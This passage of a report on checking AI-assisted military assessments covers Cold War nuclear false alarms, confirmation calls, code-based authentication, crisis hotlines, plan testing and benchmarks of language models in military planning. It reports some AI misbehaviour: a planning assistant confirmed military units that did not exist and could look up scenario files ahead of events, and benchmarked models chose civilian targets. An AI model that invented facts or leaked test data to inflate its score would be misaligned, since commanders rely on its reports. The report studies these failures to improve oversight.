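Officers also need to know when a call is necessary. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warns that leaders in a nuclear crisis may be unaware that AI has shaped what their staff tell them. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Leaders would then at least know which claims to check through a separate channel.

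### November 1979

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, collected data from satellites and radars. It sent its analysis to command posts at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data straight to these command posts, so officers there could compare two displays, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD's computers.

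On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing got into NORAD's live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the alarm in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The screens showed a mass raid, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, and NORAD's staff could not tell at first that it was false. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had found that the direct feeds contradicted the warning. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine missiles. The Pentagon convened an emergency conference call, whose participants judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began.

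Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft still took off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown told President Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. According to another National Security Archive summary, NORAD took eight minutes to reach its conclusion, and the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

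The officers could reject the warning without understanding the fault. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who inserted a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. Similarly, a reviewer who can't explain why an AI model raised an alarm can still find out in a minute that the sensors do not support it.

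### June 1980

The next alarms came from the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. NORAD continuously tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A faulty chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so the false missiles never appeared there, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

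On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and then cleared, and nobody raised an alert. The longer alarm came on 3 June. The times below come from the Defense Department's memo and from NORAD's talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*:

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
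| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 |
| 14 | The Pentagon opens a conference call |
| 32 | The Pentagon ends the conference |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's staff phoned NORAD soon after the first display, and NORAD answered that it had no sign of any launch. Hart and Goldwater do not say when NORAD answered, but they place the call before the order to start engines. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts' screens did not match. At one point a display showed 220 missiles as having already hit.

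The alert lasted half an hour because the answer given by telephone could not formally end it. The Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to a higher level to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the higher level triggered its own procedures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that no attack was under way.

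The command posts then adopted a special watch condition called Voice Tell, which kept a secure telephone connection open between them. Officers could use the line to override false computer warnings, according to a fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser sent to the defense secretary (Brzezinski, 1980). Hart and Goldwater list further changes. The new line-check message had no space for missile numbers, and under most conditions SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the bombers. NORAD also installed a display of what it was sending. Until then, its officers could truthfully tell SAC that they saw no missiles, but they had no way of knowing that their own equipment was sending SAC reports of missiles.

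An AI system could have a similar display. If the software attributes a sighting to a drone crew, it could send the crew a copy of what the commander sees. A crew that reported a water truck would notice if the display said "launcher" and could telephone to correct it.

On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false missiles reappeared. SAC's crews started their engines again. The Pentagon opened a conference after two minutes, NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. The open line may not be the only reason this alert was about half as long as the one three days earlier, because the officers had also just been through the same failure. In 1981 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, expected the technical changes to prevent a repeat, but by 1985 it had found that false events were still occurring.

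### September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw the word "launch" on a red screen, and the computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". After further alarms, the system had reported five American missiles. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor.

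Petrov had another source in the operators of a supporting service, who told him that they had registered no missiles, as he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). But the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts. He doubted the alarm partly because it had passed some 28 or 29 security checks so smoothly, and partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he later said the odds had been 50-50 at the time. He was certain only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

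The other operators' answer was probably weaker evidence than it sounds. Soviet ground radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites were meant to give about 30. If the operators were relying on ground radars, they would have seen nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either.

Petrov's call also gave his superiors a separate channel. The satellite warning may have gone to the General Staff automatically, and Forden and colleagues infer from his account that its officers were phoning him for more information. Petrov could therefore dispute the warning before anyone acted on it. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack, because it is unclear who could have ordered a launch and on what evidence.

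The Sun Journal describes Stanislav Petrov holding an intercom to his staff in one hand and a telephone to his superiors in the other. His superiors later reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook, which was hard to keep while he was holding both. A command post that relies on calls should assign the log to someone other than the officer handling them.

### A confirmation call, step by step

The same method can work for a single AI assessment. Suppose a system flags a launcher at the edge of a village, and a drone crew that did not supply the original image is already overhead. A unit could organise the call like this:

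1. Name the contact in advance. The unit keeps a printed list of who is on duty at each sensor or forward unit, with a deputy for each. A list stored only in the AI system is useless when that system fails.
2. Call on different equipment. The line should share no network, login or power supply with the system in doubt. Staff can test this by switching off the main system during an exercise and placing the call.
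3. Authenticate both speakers. Each side holds the same printed table of random codes. The caller reads out a row number, the contact answers with the code in that row, and then they swap roles. Both cross out the codes they have used, so that a recording of the call is of no use to an impostor.
4. Ask a prepared question that does not reveal the expected answer. "What vehicles do you see at this grid reference?" is better than "Can you confirm the launcher?" The contact also says when they last looked and whether they are reading from the sensor or from a shared screen.
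5. Ask what the sensor could have missed. A drone camera looking through cloud can't rule out a launcher.
6. Stop at the time limit. If the launcher may leave in ten minutes, the unit might allow three minutes for the call, including a second attempt.
7. Follow the rule for the answer received. The unit writes this rule beforehand, because people under pressure may otherwise read whatever they expect into an unclear reply.

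For a strike on the suspected launcher, the rule could be:

| Result of the call | Next step |
|---|---|
| The contact describes a launcher unprompted | Count it as a second source |
| The contact clearly sees something else | Hold the strike and get another look |
| The sensor could not have seen the vehicle | Leave the estimate unchanged |
| Nobody answers in time | Try the second route, and hold the strike if that fails too |
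| The contact gives a wrong code | Disregard the answer and report a possible intruder |

The AI may still be right when the crew contradicts it, because the crew may be watching the truck next to the launcher. The staff should therefore repeat the coordinates before they discard the alert. In air defence, waiting can also kill people, so the last resort may have to be different.

The second step is easy to get wrong. In the autumn of 1961, a signal board at SAC headquarters indicated trouble at the radar stations that watched for missiles over the Arctic. The officers tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado, but those lines were dead too. SAC had several circuits so that one fault would not cut them all, but they all ran through the point where the fault occurred. According to *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), the silence looked like the result of an attack for just over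 four minutes, and SAC's commander ordered his bombers to the runways. Two telephones from different suppliers may likewise use the same cable out of the building.

### Delay and overload

Finding the right person may take up most of the time a call needs, and an open line removes that delay. Before a test on 6 March 1980, NORAD had set up a voice connection with all the users of its warnings. An operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), everyone concerned knew about the problem immediately, and no forces reacted. The users had also had 72 hours' notice of the test, which they would not have before a real fault.

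A conference call can be fast even when the missiles are real. Later that month, the Soviet Union test-fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and one track's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the White House joined the call within a minute. The call ended after five minutes, once participants knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

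Five minutes is still far too long for a ship's crew with 90 seconds before impact. They need a radar operator already on the line, or a second sensor display beside the first. With a little more time, a commander can take a protective step during the call. SAC's crews started their engines while officers checked the warning, and shut them down when the warning proved false.

A busy staff faces a different delay. If each call takes four minutes, confirming 1,000 targets in a day requires almost 67 hours of talking. Three lines could just carry this load in theory, but queues form well before a line is fully busy. If requests arrive at random and the calls vary in length, the average wait for a single line is roughly:

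wait = call length × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of the time that the line is in use. With four-minute calls, the results are:

| Requests per hour | Line in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 per cent | 3 minutes |
| 12 | 80 per cent | 16 minutes |
| 14 | 93 per cent | 56 minutes |

At 12 requests an hour, a second line with its own operator cuts the wait from 16 minutes to less than one. The sensor crews also need enough people, because a drone pilot can't watch the road properly while constantly on the telephone.

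Staff could also reserve calls for assessments where an error would kill many people and the answer could still change the decision. Staff in the American warning system sorted cases in a similar way. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences, or nearly seven a day. They held another 147 for detections that might have threatened North America, and only four went to the higher level that brought in senior leaders. If one target in ten meets both conditions for a call, the 1,000 targets would require less than seven hours of calls. Calls about a few of the other targets, chosen at random, would show whether staff are choosing the right ones.

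### Jamming, impersonation and rumours

An enemy who knows about the call may jam the radio link to the drone crew. A buried cable can't be jammed from a distance, although someone can cut it. A second radio on another frequency helps if one jammer can't cover both. Short prepared answers are easier to get through jamming than speech. A choice among 16 answers takes four bits, and a 60-bit authentication code brings the total to 64. Five seconds of heavily compressed speech takes about 12,000 bits, so a transmitter could repeat the coded answer more than 180 times in the same number of bits.

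A dead line is some evidence of an attack. Suppose the line is out of order 1 per cent of the time in peace, and an enemy would cut it in half of all attacks. Finding it dead then multiplies the odds of an attack by 50. If those odds were 1 in 10,000 beforehand, they are now 1 in 200, which may justify sheltering troops or starting engines but is far from enough for retaliation. The evidence is weaker if the line often fails in peacetime. If a cheap radio is down a quarter of the time, for example, its silence only doubles the odds.

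AI can now imitate a familiar voice, which makes the voice poor proof of identity. In *Securing the Signal*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Steins (2025) rates voiceprints as medium in security and high in risk of misuse. Iris scans do better on both counts, but they need a scanner at each end. Printed codes are cheaper. A code of three random letters has 17,576 possibilities, so an impostor with one guess will almost certainly fail, however good the imitation.

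Codes alone do not stop a relay attack. An impostor can phone the headquarters and the drone crew at the same time, relay each side's challenges and replies to the other, then change the message once both have authenticated. This is much harder if the officer hangs up on any incoming call and dials the number on the printed list, ignoring any number the caller offers. An enemy inside the telephone exchange could still redirect that call, which is a reason to keep the second route on other equipment. A stolen code table defeats the check, so units have to replace the tables often and cancel them quickly after a loss.

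Even an authentic caller can pass on a rumour. On 3 June 1980, while the other command posts were trying to end the alarm, the Atlantic Command reported signs of submarine-launched missiles that did not exist, according to *3/6 June False Indications*. An open conference spreads such a claim to everyone at once. The chair can limit the damage by asking speakers to begin each report with "observed" or "relayed" and name the sensor. The log-keeper then counts only observed reports as evidence, and the chair has someone trace the others.

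### Hotlines between adversaries

Governments sometimes need to check an assessment with the country it concerns. A hotline lets the other side share facts that only it knows, for example that a missile launch is a test or that a unit has crossed a border by mistake. As part of their hotline arrangements, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol in 1976 on special messages called NUCFLASH. The protocol may have remained entirely secret until the Jimmy Carter Presidential Library released it in 2013.

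A denial over a hotline is very weak evidence by itself, because an attacker would probably deny launching too. If an innocent government would deny an attack 99 per cent of the time and an attacker 90 per cent, the denial multiplies the odds of innocence by only 1.1. An admission is more informative, because few governments would falsely confess to an accidental launch. Details also help if the other side can check them. For example, a radar crew can compare the claim "one research rocket from this site, heading north" with the track on its screen.

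Steins considers four ways in which crisis channels fail and proposes remedies for each:

| Failure | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No shared rules for using the line | US-Russian line in Syria | Voluntary norms, including staff on duty at all hours |
| Threats or deliberate silence | China's conditions for closer contact | The same norms, plus regular use in calm periods |
| AI impersonation | Fake video of Kyiv's mayor | Biometric checks and preset codes |
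| Cyber attack or electromagnetic pulse | Blackout during a crisis | A hardened network of satellite links and relays |

In Syria, American and Russian officers first used their telephone line to keep their forces apart, but Russia later used it for ambiguous threats. Before one attack, Russia told the Americans to leave a position. The Americans answered that they were staying, but Russia misread their intent, attacked, and suffered dozens of casualties. Better equipment would not have prevented the clash, because the line worked and the Americans' answer was true.

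A government may also choose not to answer. China did not respond over crisis channels after the United States found a Chinese surveillance balloon in its airspace in 2023. In a later working paper, China supported better communication, but only after broader security conditions improve. An American officer who gets no answer from Beijing therefore can't tell whether China has decided not to reply or the line is broken. Daily test messages, like those the American and Russian risk reduction centres have exchanged, would help each side notice technical faults before a crisis and recognise a refusal during one.

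Steins's preset codes would give each short signal a fixed meaning, such as "No launch detected". This avoids mistranslation and gives a forger less room to improvise than a faked video call would. But a code or an iris scan proves only who sent the message. The message could still be false, because a president can lie and an officer may be reading from a faulty AI display. The hardened network also has a political weakness, because rivals would have to agree on its technical standards and trust shared equipment.

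### Notices of AI failures

International agreements on military AI have focused on who may decide to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch. Their agreement is not binding and does not cover what one side should tell the other if an AI warning system fails. Shanahan notes that an early draft of the US declaration on responsible military AI covered human control of nuclear decisions, but that the published text does not mention nuclear weapons.

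The Federation of American Scientists recommends that two or more nuclear powers set up dedicated channels for discussing AI in nuclear command, beginning with shared terms and confidence-building measures. These talks could prepare for a crisis, but officers would still need a line staffed around the clock. Steins suggests linking crisis channels to notices of events such as missile tests, and governments could add AI failures to that list. A government could then report that a warning was false, which forces had moved because of it and when they would stand down, without having to reveal how its software works.

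The United States and the Soviet Union had no such exchange after the false alarm of November 1979. Five days later, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials argued over the wording of a reply and briefed their NATO allies before sending it. In the reply, which reached the Soviet embassy on 4 December, 20 days after the complaint, the Americans called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". When the alarms recurred the next year, reporters asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw American forces go on alert and responded by raising their own alert level. A US defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

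The main danger of a notice system is that an attacker could blame real preparations on a software fault. The receiving side should therefore check the notice against its own satellite images. If the sender has promised that its bombers will shut down their engines within 20 minutes, an infrared image taken after half an hour can show whether they have.

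## Checking forecasts, priorities and plans

A drone crew can confirm whether a truck is a missile launcher, but it can't observe an attack that the enemy has not yet decided to make or see whether a plan will work. Staff can still catch many bad forecasts and plans by testing the assumptions and evidence behind them, and some of these tests take only minutes.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), a retired colonel at the US Army War College, borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, has a right answer that more data can help to find. A mystery, such as what the enemy will do next, has no answer that anyone can confirm in advance. He adds that a plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation.

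If one plan has a 60 per cent chance of success and the only alternative has 45 per cent, a commander who picks the better plan will still fail 40 per cent of the time. An army would have to carry out each plan about 170 times to tell them apart by their results at the usual statistical standards. Small, frequent forecasts are easier to score. If a system predicts every day which enemy units will move within 24 hours, staff can check its calibration after a few months. They would learn little from that record about how well the system predicts a rare event such as an invasion.

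### Testing a plan

Hard limits, such as fuel, are the quickest thing to check. Suppose a plan sends an aircraft 900 kilometres to a target at 800 kilometres an hour, keeps it there for 20 minutes and returns it at the same speed. The flight takes two hours and 35 minutes, so an aircraft with fuel for two and a half hours will not get back. Software can run this test on hundreds of plans in seconds, but it should take the fuel figures from the squadron's records, not from the plan itself. A plan can pass the test and still be a bad one for other reasons. If a plan fails, it may only need a tanker or a shorter wait at the target, so staff should try to repair it before they discard it.

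The next step is to mark each statement in the plan as observed, assumed or forecast. "The bridge is intact" may look like a fact even if it comes from a week-old report. A long list of assumptions can make a plan risky even when each one looks safe. If a plan depends on ten independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 per cent.

Staff can find out which assumptions matter by changing one at a time. Suppose a route over the bridge succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the bridge stands and 20 per cent if it does not, while a route through a ford succeeds 55 per cent of the time either way. With *p* as the chance that the bridge stands, the bridge route is better when:

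0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) > 0.55, or *p* > 0.58

Analysts who are 90 per cent sure of their judgement about the bridge can check something else, but if they are only 60 per cent sure, they should send the drone to the bridge.

Staff should first repeat the question unchanged. If a language model's answers already vary between runs, a different answer after a change of input means little. An answer that never changes when the input does is also a warning sign. If staff delete a bridge from the map and the system still sends a column across it, the recommendation does not depend on the map.

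The same test works for priorities. Suppose a system scores targets from 0 to 10 on military value and on urgency. A radar station gets 8 and 4, and a missile battery gets 5 and 9. The radar station comes first only if military value carries more than 62.5 per cent of the weight. The commander can decide whether that weighting reflects the aim of the operation, but only after seeing the weights.

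With more time, staff can run the plan in a simulation. *IFPV* (2026), a paper on automated planning, notes that traditional combat simulations follow handwritten rules, which people can inspect and repeat. Many newer ones use language models to play the participants. They focus on strategy and narrative and neglect movement and weapons. Such a simulation might show a strike succeeding with missiles that can't reach the target.

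Even a good simulation tests a plan only against the enemy its designers imagined. If the plan succeeds in 70 of 100 runs, its true success rate in that simulation is probably between 60 and 78 per cent. But if both the planning software and the simulation assume that the enemy will stay put, another 10,000 runs will not reveal whether that assumption is wrong. Staff learn more by changing the enemy's behaviour between runs, or by having an officer play the enemy.

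### An attack or an exercise

Suppose an AI system reports an 83 per cent chance of an attack within three days. Tanks have moved towards the border, radio traffic has risen and field hospitals have gone up. The system started from a 5 per cent chance of attack. In its data, signs like these came before 95 per cent of attacks and occurred in 1 per cent of ordinary weeks. Bayes' rule combines these figures to give 83 per cent.

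The arithmetic is correct, but this is not an ordinary week. The neighbouring army holds an exercise every autumn, and 95 per cent of exercises involve the same movements. The movements fit an exercise as well as they fit an attack. If those are the only realistic explanations, the chance of attack is still 5 per cent, and photographs of more tanks would not change it.

Analysts therefore have to look for something that an attacker needs and an exercise does not. The percentages below are invented:

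| Observation | Before an attack | During an exercise | Chance of attack if seen | Chance of attack if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tanks arrive | 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Blood supplies reach the field hospitals | 70 per cent | 5 per cent | 42 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| Engineers clear lanes through their own minefields | 60 per cent | 2 per cent | 61 per cent | 2 per cent |
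| The army books trains home for next week | 20 per cent | 80 per cent | 1.3 per cent | 17 per cent |

If analysts see both the blood and the cleared lanes, the chance of an attack rises to about 96 per cent, assuming the two signs are unrelated apart from their link to an attack. An unusually realistic exercise might include both, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. The last column applies only where analysts had a clear view. An attacker can also mislead observers cheaply by booking trains.

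Writing such a table takes a few minutes, but collecting the observations probably takes hours. Meanwhile, the military exercise is no reason to dismiss the warning, because an exercise can be cover for an attack. A 5 per cent chance of invasion may justify recalling crews from leave.

In Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), an AI system flags armoured vehicles that are too spread out for defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, and search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either idea. Pfaff calls this abductive reasoning, which means choosing the most plausible explanation and then testing it. In his example, soldiers infer that the vehicles are trying to avoid detection because they are far apart, which makes them harder to detect. But the vehicles might equally be waiting for fuel, and the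 reasoning is useful only if somebody writes down such alternatives.

### Pfaff's three kinds of fit

Pfaff doubts that past accuracy is enough to justify trust in forecasts and plans. He proposes judging how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data suits its surroundings, and divides this into three kinds of fit with 13 measures in all:

- Representational fit is how well the system presents the situation. Its measures are fidelity, efficiency and survivability, scalability and flexibility, detection of anomalies and trends, representation of uncertainty, and intelligibility.
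- Inferential fit is how well people and software form explanations. Its measures are plausibility, coherence, fit with the context, and value for guiding action.
- Output and adaptive fit is how good the resulting decisions are and how well the system learns from them. Its measures are output quality, responsiveness to feedback, and capacity to reassess.

Staffs would rescore every measure in each decision cycle and watch the trend. This could reveal that a system's assessments are gradually diverging from conditions on the battlefield, even when nobody can tell whether its latest forecast is right.

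A staff could not do all of this in minutes. For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and the detection rate (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In the earlier launcher example, a precision of 27 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent give an F1 score of 0.41. Staff need an audit to calculate this score, because they have to know how many launchers the system missed. Output quality takes even longer to assess, and Pfaff accepts that nobody can assess it fully until after the decision. He also sets no pass marks, so two staffs could score the same system very differently.

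Staff can score plausibility quickly enough to do it under time pressure. They list the competing explanations, including the possibility that nothing unusual is happening, and score each one on whether it explains, ignores or contradicts each piece of evidence. Three explanations and six pieces of evidence require 18 judgements, which take three minutes at ten seconds each. Staff could score plausibility and coherence for each important forecast and leave the other measures for a weekly review.

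Two parts of the proposal need care. Pfaff wants "cognitive resonance", a match between a system's recommendations and the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A system that always agreed with the commander would score well on that measure. He also considers a fit good enough if it is better than the competitors', and compares an army to a predator that needs to catch only some of its prey. The comparison suits missed opportunities, but not errors such as a mistaken strike on a school, which do far more harm than a failed hunt.

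### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools. The Air Force compared crews working by hand with either the tools' output or crews using the tools. A follow-on in May 2026, called MASH, linked several tools together.

| Experiment | Speed | Quality of the results |
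|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | About seven times faster with AI | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2 | AI: 10 plans in 8 seconds. People: 3 in 16 minutes | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 3 | AI: under a minute. People: about 19 minutes | Best tool: 97 per cent viable. People: 48 per cent |
| MASH | Five or six taskings in the time of one | Analysis still under way after the event |

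In the first experiment, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with AI, according to ExecutiveGov. Practice may have made them faster the second time, though it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, seven teams used tools that had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent. Someone who traced the cause of a few bad plans could therefore have fixed many at once.

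Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Checking such plans takes up much of the time saved. If an officer spends one minute on each of ten plans, the total time rises from eight seconds to about ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes for three plans made by hand. Checking 300 solutions to one problem at that rate would take five hours, so the software has to rank or discard most of them before anyone looks.

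The third experiment, in September, asked for complete courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting units. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which reports the experiment for the Air Force, shows that it produced the most striking result for AI. But the experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the conditions favoured the software. The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the crews often misremembered. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten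 the documents for its software.

The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the scores of the others. The organisers added the effects of weather by hand, so the experiment was a weak test of the kind of error Claude had described. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

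Still, the result is a problem for relying on human review, because people who produce viable plans only 48 per cent of the time under this pressure may also struggle to recognise a bad plan from a machine. A crew that rejected the best tool's plan and wrote its own would usually have done worse. Even so, if errors are unrelated, ten plans that are each 97 per cent likely to be viable have a 26 per cent chance of including at least one that is not.

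DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes how, in MASH, one tool identified objects, another matched weapons to them and a third wrote the plans. Linked tools pass on their mistakes. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. Reviewers can limit this by checking the identification before they read the plan. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says the experiments are moving on to ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. Scoring plans as viable or not will be harder for such problems.

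### An assistant that distracted its users

Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested how well people performed with an AI planning assistant. Ten employees of a defence company, none with military experience, protected a simulated site by directing a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle in response to intruders, accidents and false alarms. Each person did the task with and without the assistant, at a slow pace with five threats and at a fast pace with 14. The order varied between participants, so practice is unlikely to explain the results.

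At the fast pace, participants investigated 83.6 per cent of threats (about 12) without the assistant and 67.1 per cent (about nine) with it. They resolved about 42 per cent either way. Eye tracking showed that participants with the assistant spent about a fifth of their time looking at it and watched the simulation about a quarter less, which may explain why they investigated fewer threats. On average, they asked it only one substantial question per session.

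Most of the advice looked credible to the researchers, but some failed basic feasibility checks. When asked, the assistant confirmed that more armed units were available, although the site had only one. It also placed the main entrance on the north side, where there was water. Price and colleagues recommend automatically checking advice against rules, doctrine and physical limits such as unit positions.

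The researchers also found that the assistant had access to the simulation's scenario files and could reveal coming events if a user asked. This access can make planning software appear very good at forecasting, so testers have to remove it before they trust the software's score.

The study tested ten civilians on a simple task with 2024-era OpenAI models, so its results don't establish how trained officers would do with current software. In the Air Force's experiments, trained crews finished more work with AI. The display may explain the difference, since the assistant produced dense text in a separate window.

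### Benchmarks of military planning

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent language models on mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before it proposes plans. For each of ten invented crises, the models read ten to twelve documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another AI model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts.

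The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements whose answers were stated outright in a single document, 49 per cent of those that combined several facts, and 33 per cent of those that required a judgement that was not in any document. They were especially weak on the information a commander would need next, at 31 per cent.

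About 60 per cent of the unmet requirements were omissions, and under 2 per cent were false or unsupported statements. A reviewer who only reads a brief for mistakes will therefore miss most of what is wrong with it. Writing a short list of what the brief must cover and checking for each item works better. It also helps to check for false certainty. In the section listing known facts, models made the errors that the experts had anticipated, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, in 44 per cent of the possible cases.

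No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so 62 per cent may be better or worse than a staff would achieve in the same time. The grading is reasonably sound. The AI grader agreed with the majority of four planners on 78 per cent of the items where they had a majority, and the planners often disagreed with each other. But nobody used the briefs to write a plan or measured an outcome.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6's decisions scored 0.94 in open terrain and 0.80 in cities, while DeepSeek-V3.2's scored 0.85 and 0.64. Compliance with the laws of war ranged from 92 per cent for Claude to 31 per cent for a small Llama model that runs on a laptop. Compressing the Llama model to run faster cut its compliance to 7.5 per cent, so a unit can't assume that a model's test results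 still apply after it is compressed.

The three AI models that graded the decisions in *WARBENCH* were also among the nine models tested. They used checklists written by experts in military law, which limits favouritism but does not rule it out. The scores measure agreement with those checklists, not whether a decision would have worked.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three older models act as governments in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Gemini-2.5 ordered an average of 0.9 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, and LLaMA-3.1 ordered 3.47. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on, which single-question tests would miss. Drinkall does not compare the decisions with correct answers or claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

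None of these benchmarks scores forecasts of a real enemy's intent against what the enemy later did. They also leave out the officer who reads the advice, although a commander needs to know whether the officer decides better with it than without it.

### Options that never reach the commander

A reviewer can run every check on the plans a system displays and still miss a better one that it discarded. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that ranked lists narrow a commander's choices before any review begins. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people see the alternatives but give the machine's choice too much weight. Telling commanders to be more sceptical does not help when the alternatives never appear. He wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its uncertainty, even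 if that takes longer.

Talbert saw this happen in an exercise where an AI system searched hotel camera footage for a role-player. The man left by a side exit in a simple disguise, with his head down. The system ranked that camera's footage lower and showed better matches from elsewhere. An analyst found him only after another sensor suggested that he had left. The analyst then rewound the video and recognised his uneven walk.

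Human staffs filter options too. In DASH 2, people produced three plans where the software produced ten. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a particular reconnaissance aircraft (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He valued the software for suggesting options he would not have thought of.

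Human staffs also discard options before a commander sees them, but relying on a single ranked list from software has two disadvantages. Staffs have different habits, so one may think of an option that another overlooks, whereas every headquarters using the same software may miss the same option. A commander can also ask a staff officer what the team rejected and why, but can get that information from software only if its designers made it keep the rejected options and the reasons.

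A long list of plans does not help if the plans are nearly identical. The top five of 300 may all send the same aircraft by the same route at slightly different times. Staff with a few minutes can ask for the best plan that uses a different kind of force, the best plan that waits a day, and the rule that eliminated the most options. If that rule is "no aircraft available after 18:00", staff can call the squadron to check it and may recover many of the eliminated options.

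## How people over-trust and under-trust AI advice

Even with good test records, a second sensor and a working telephone line, an officer has to decide whether to believe the software. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss what the system did not flag, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is right.

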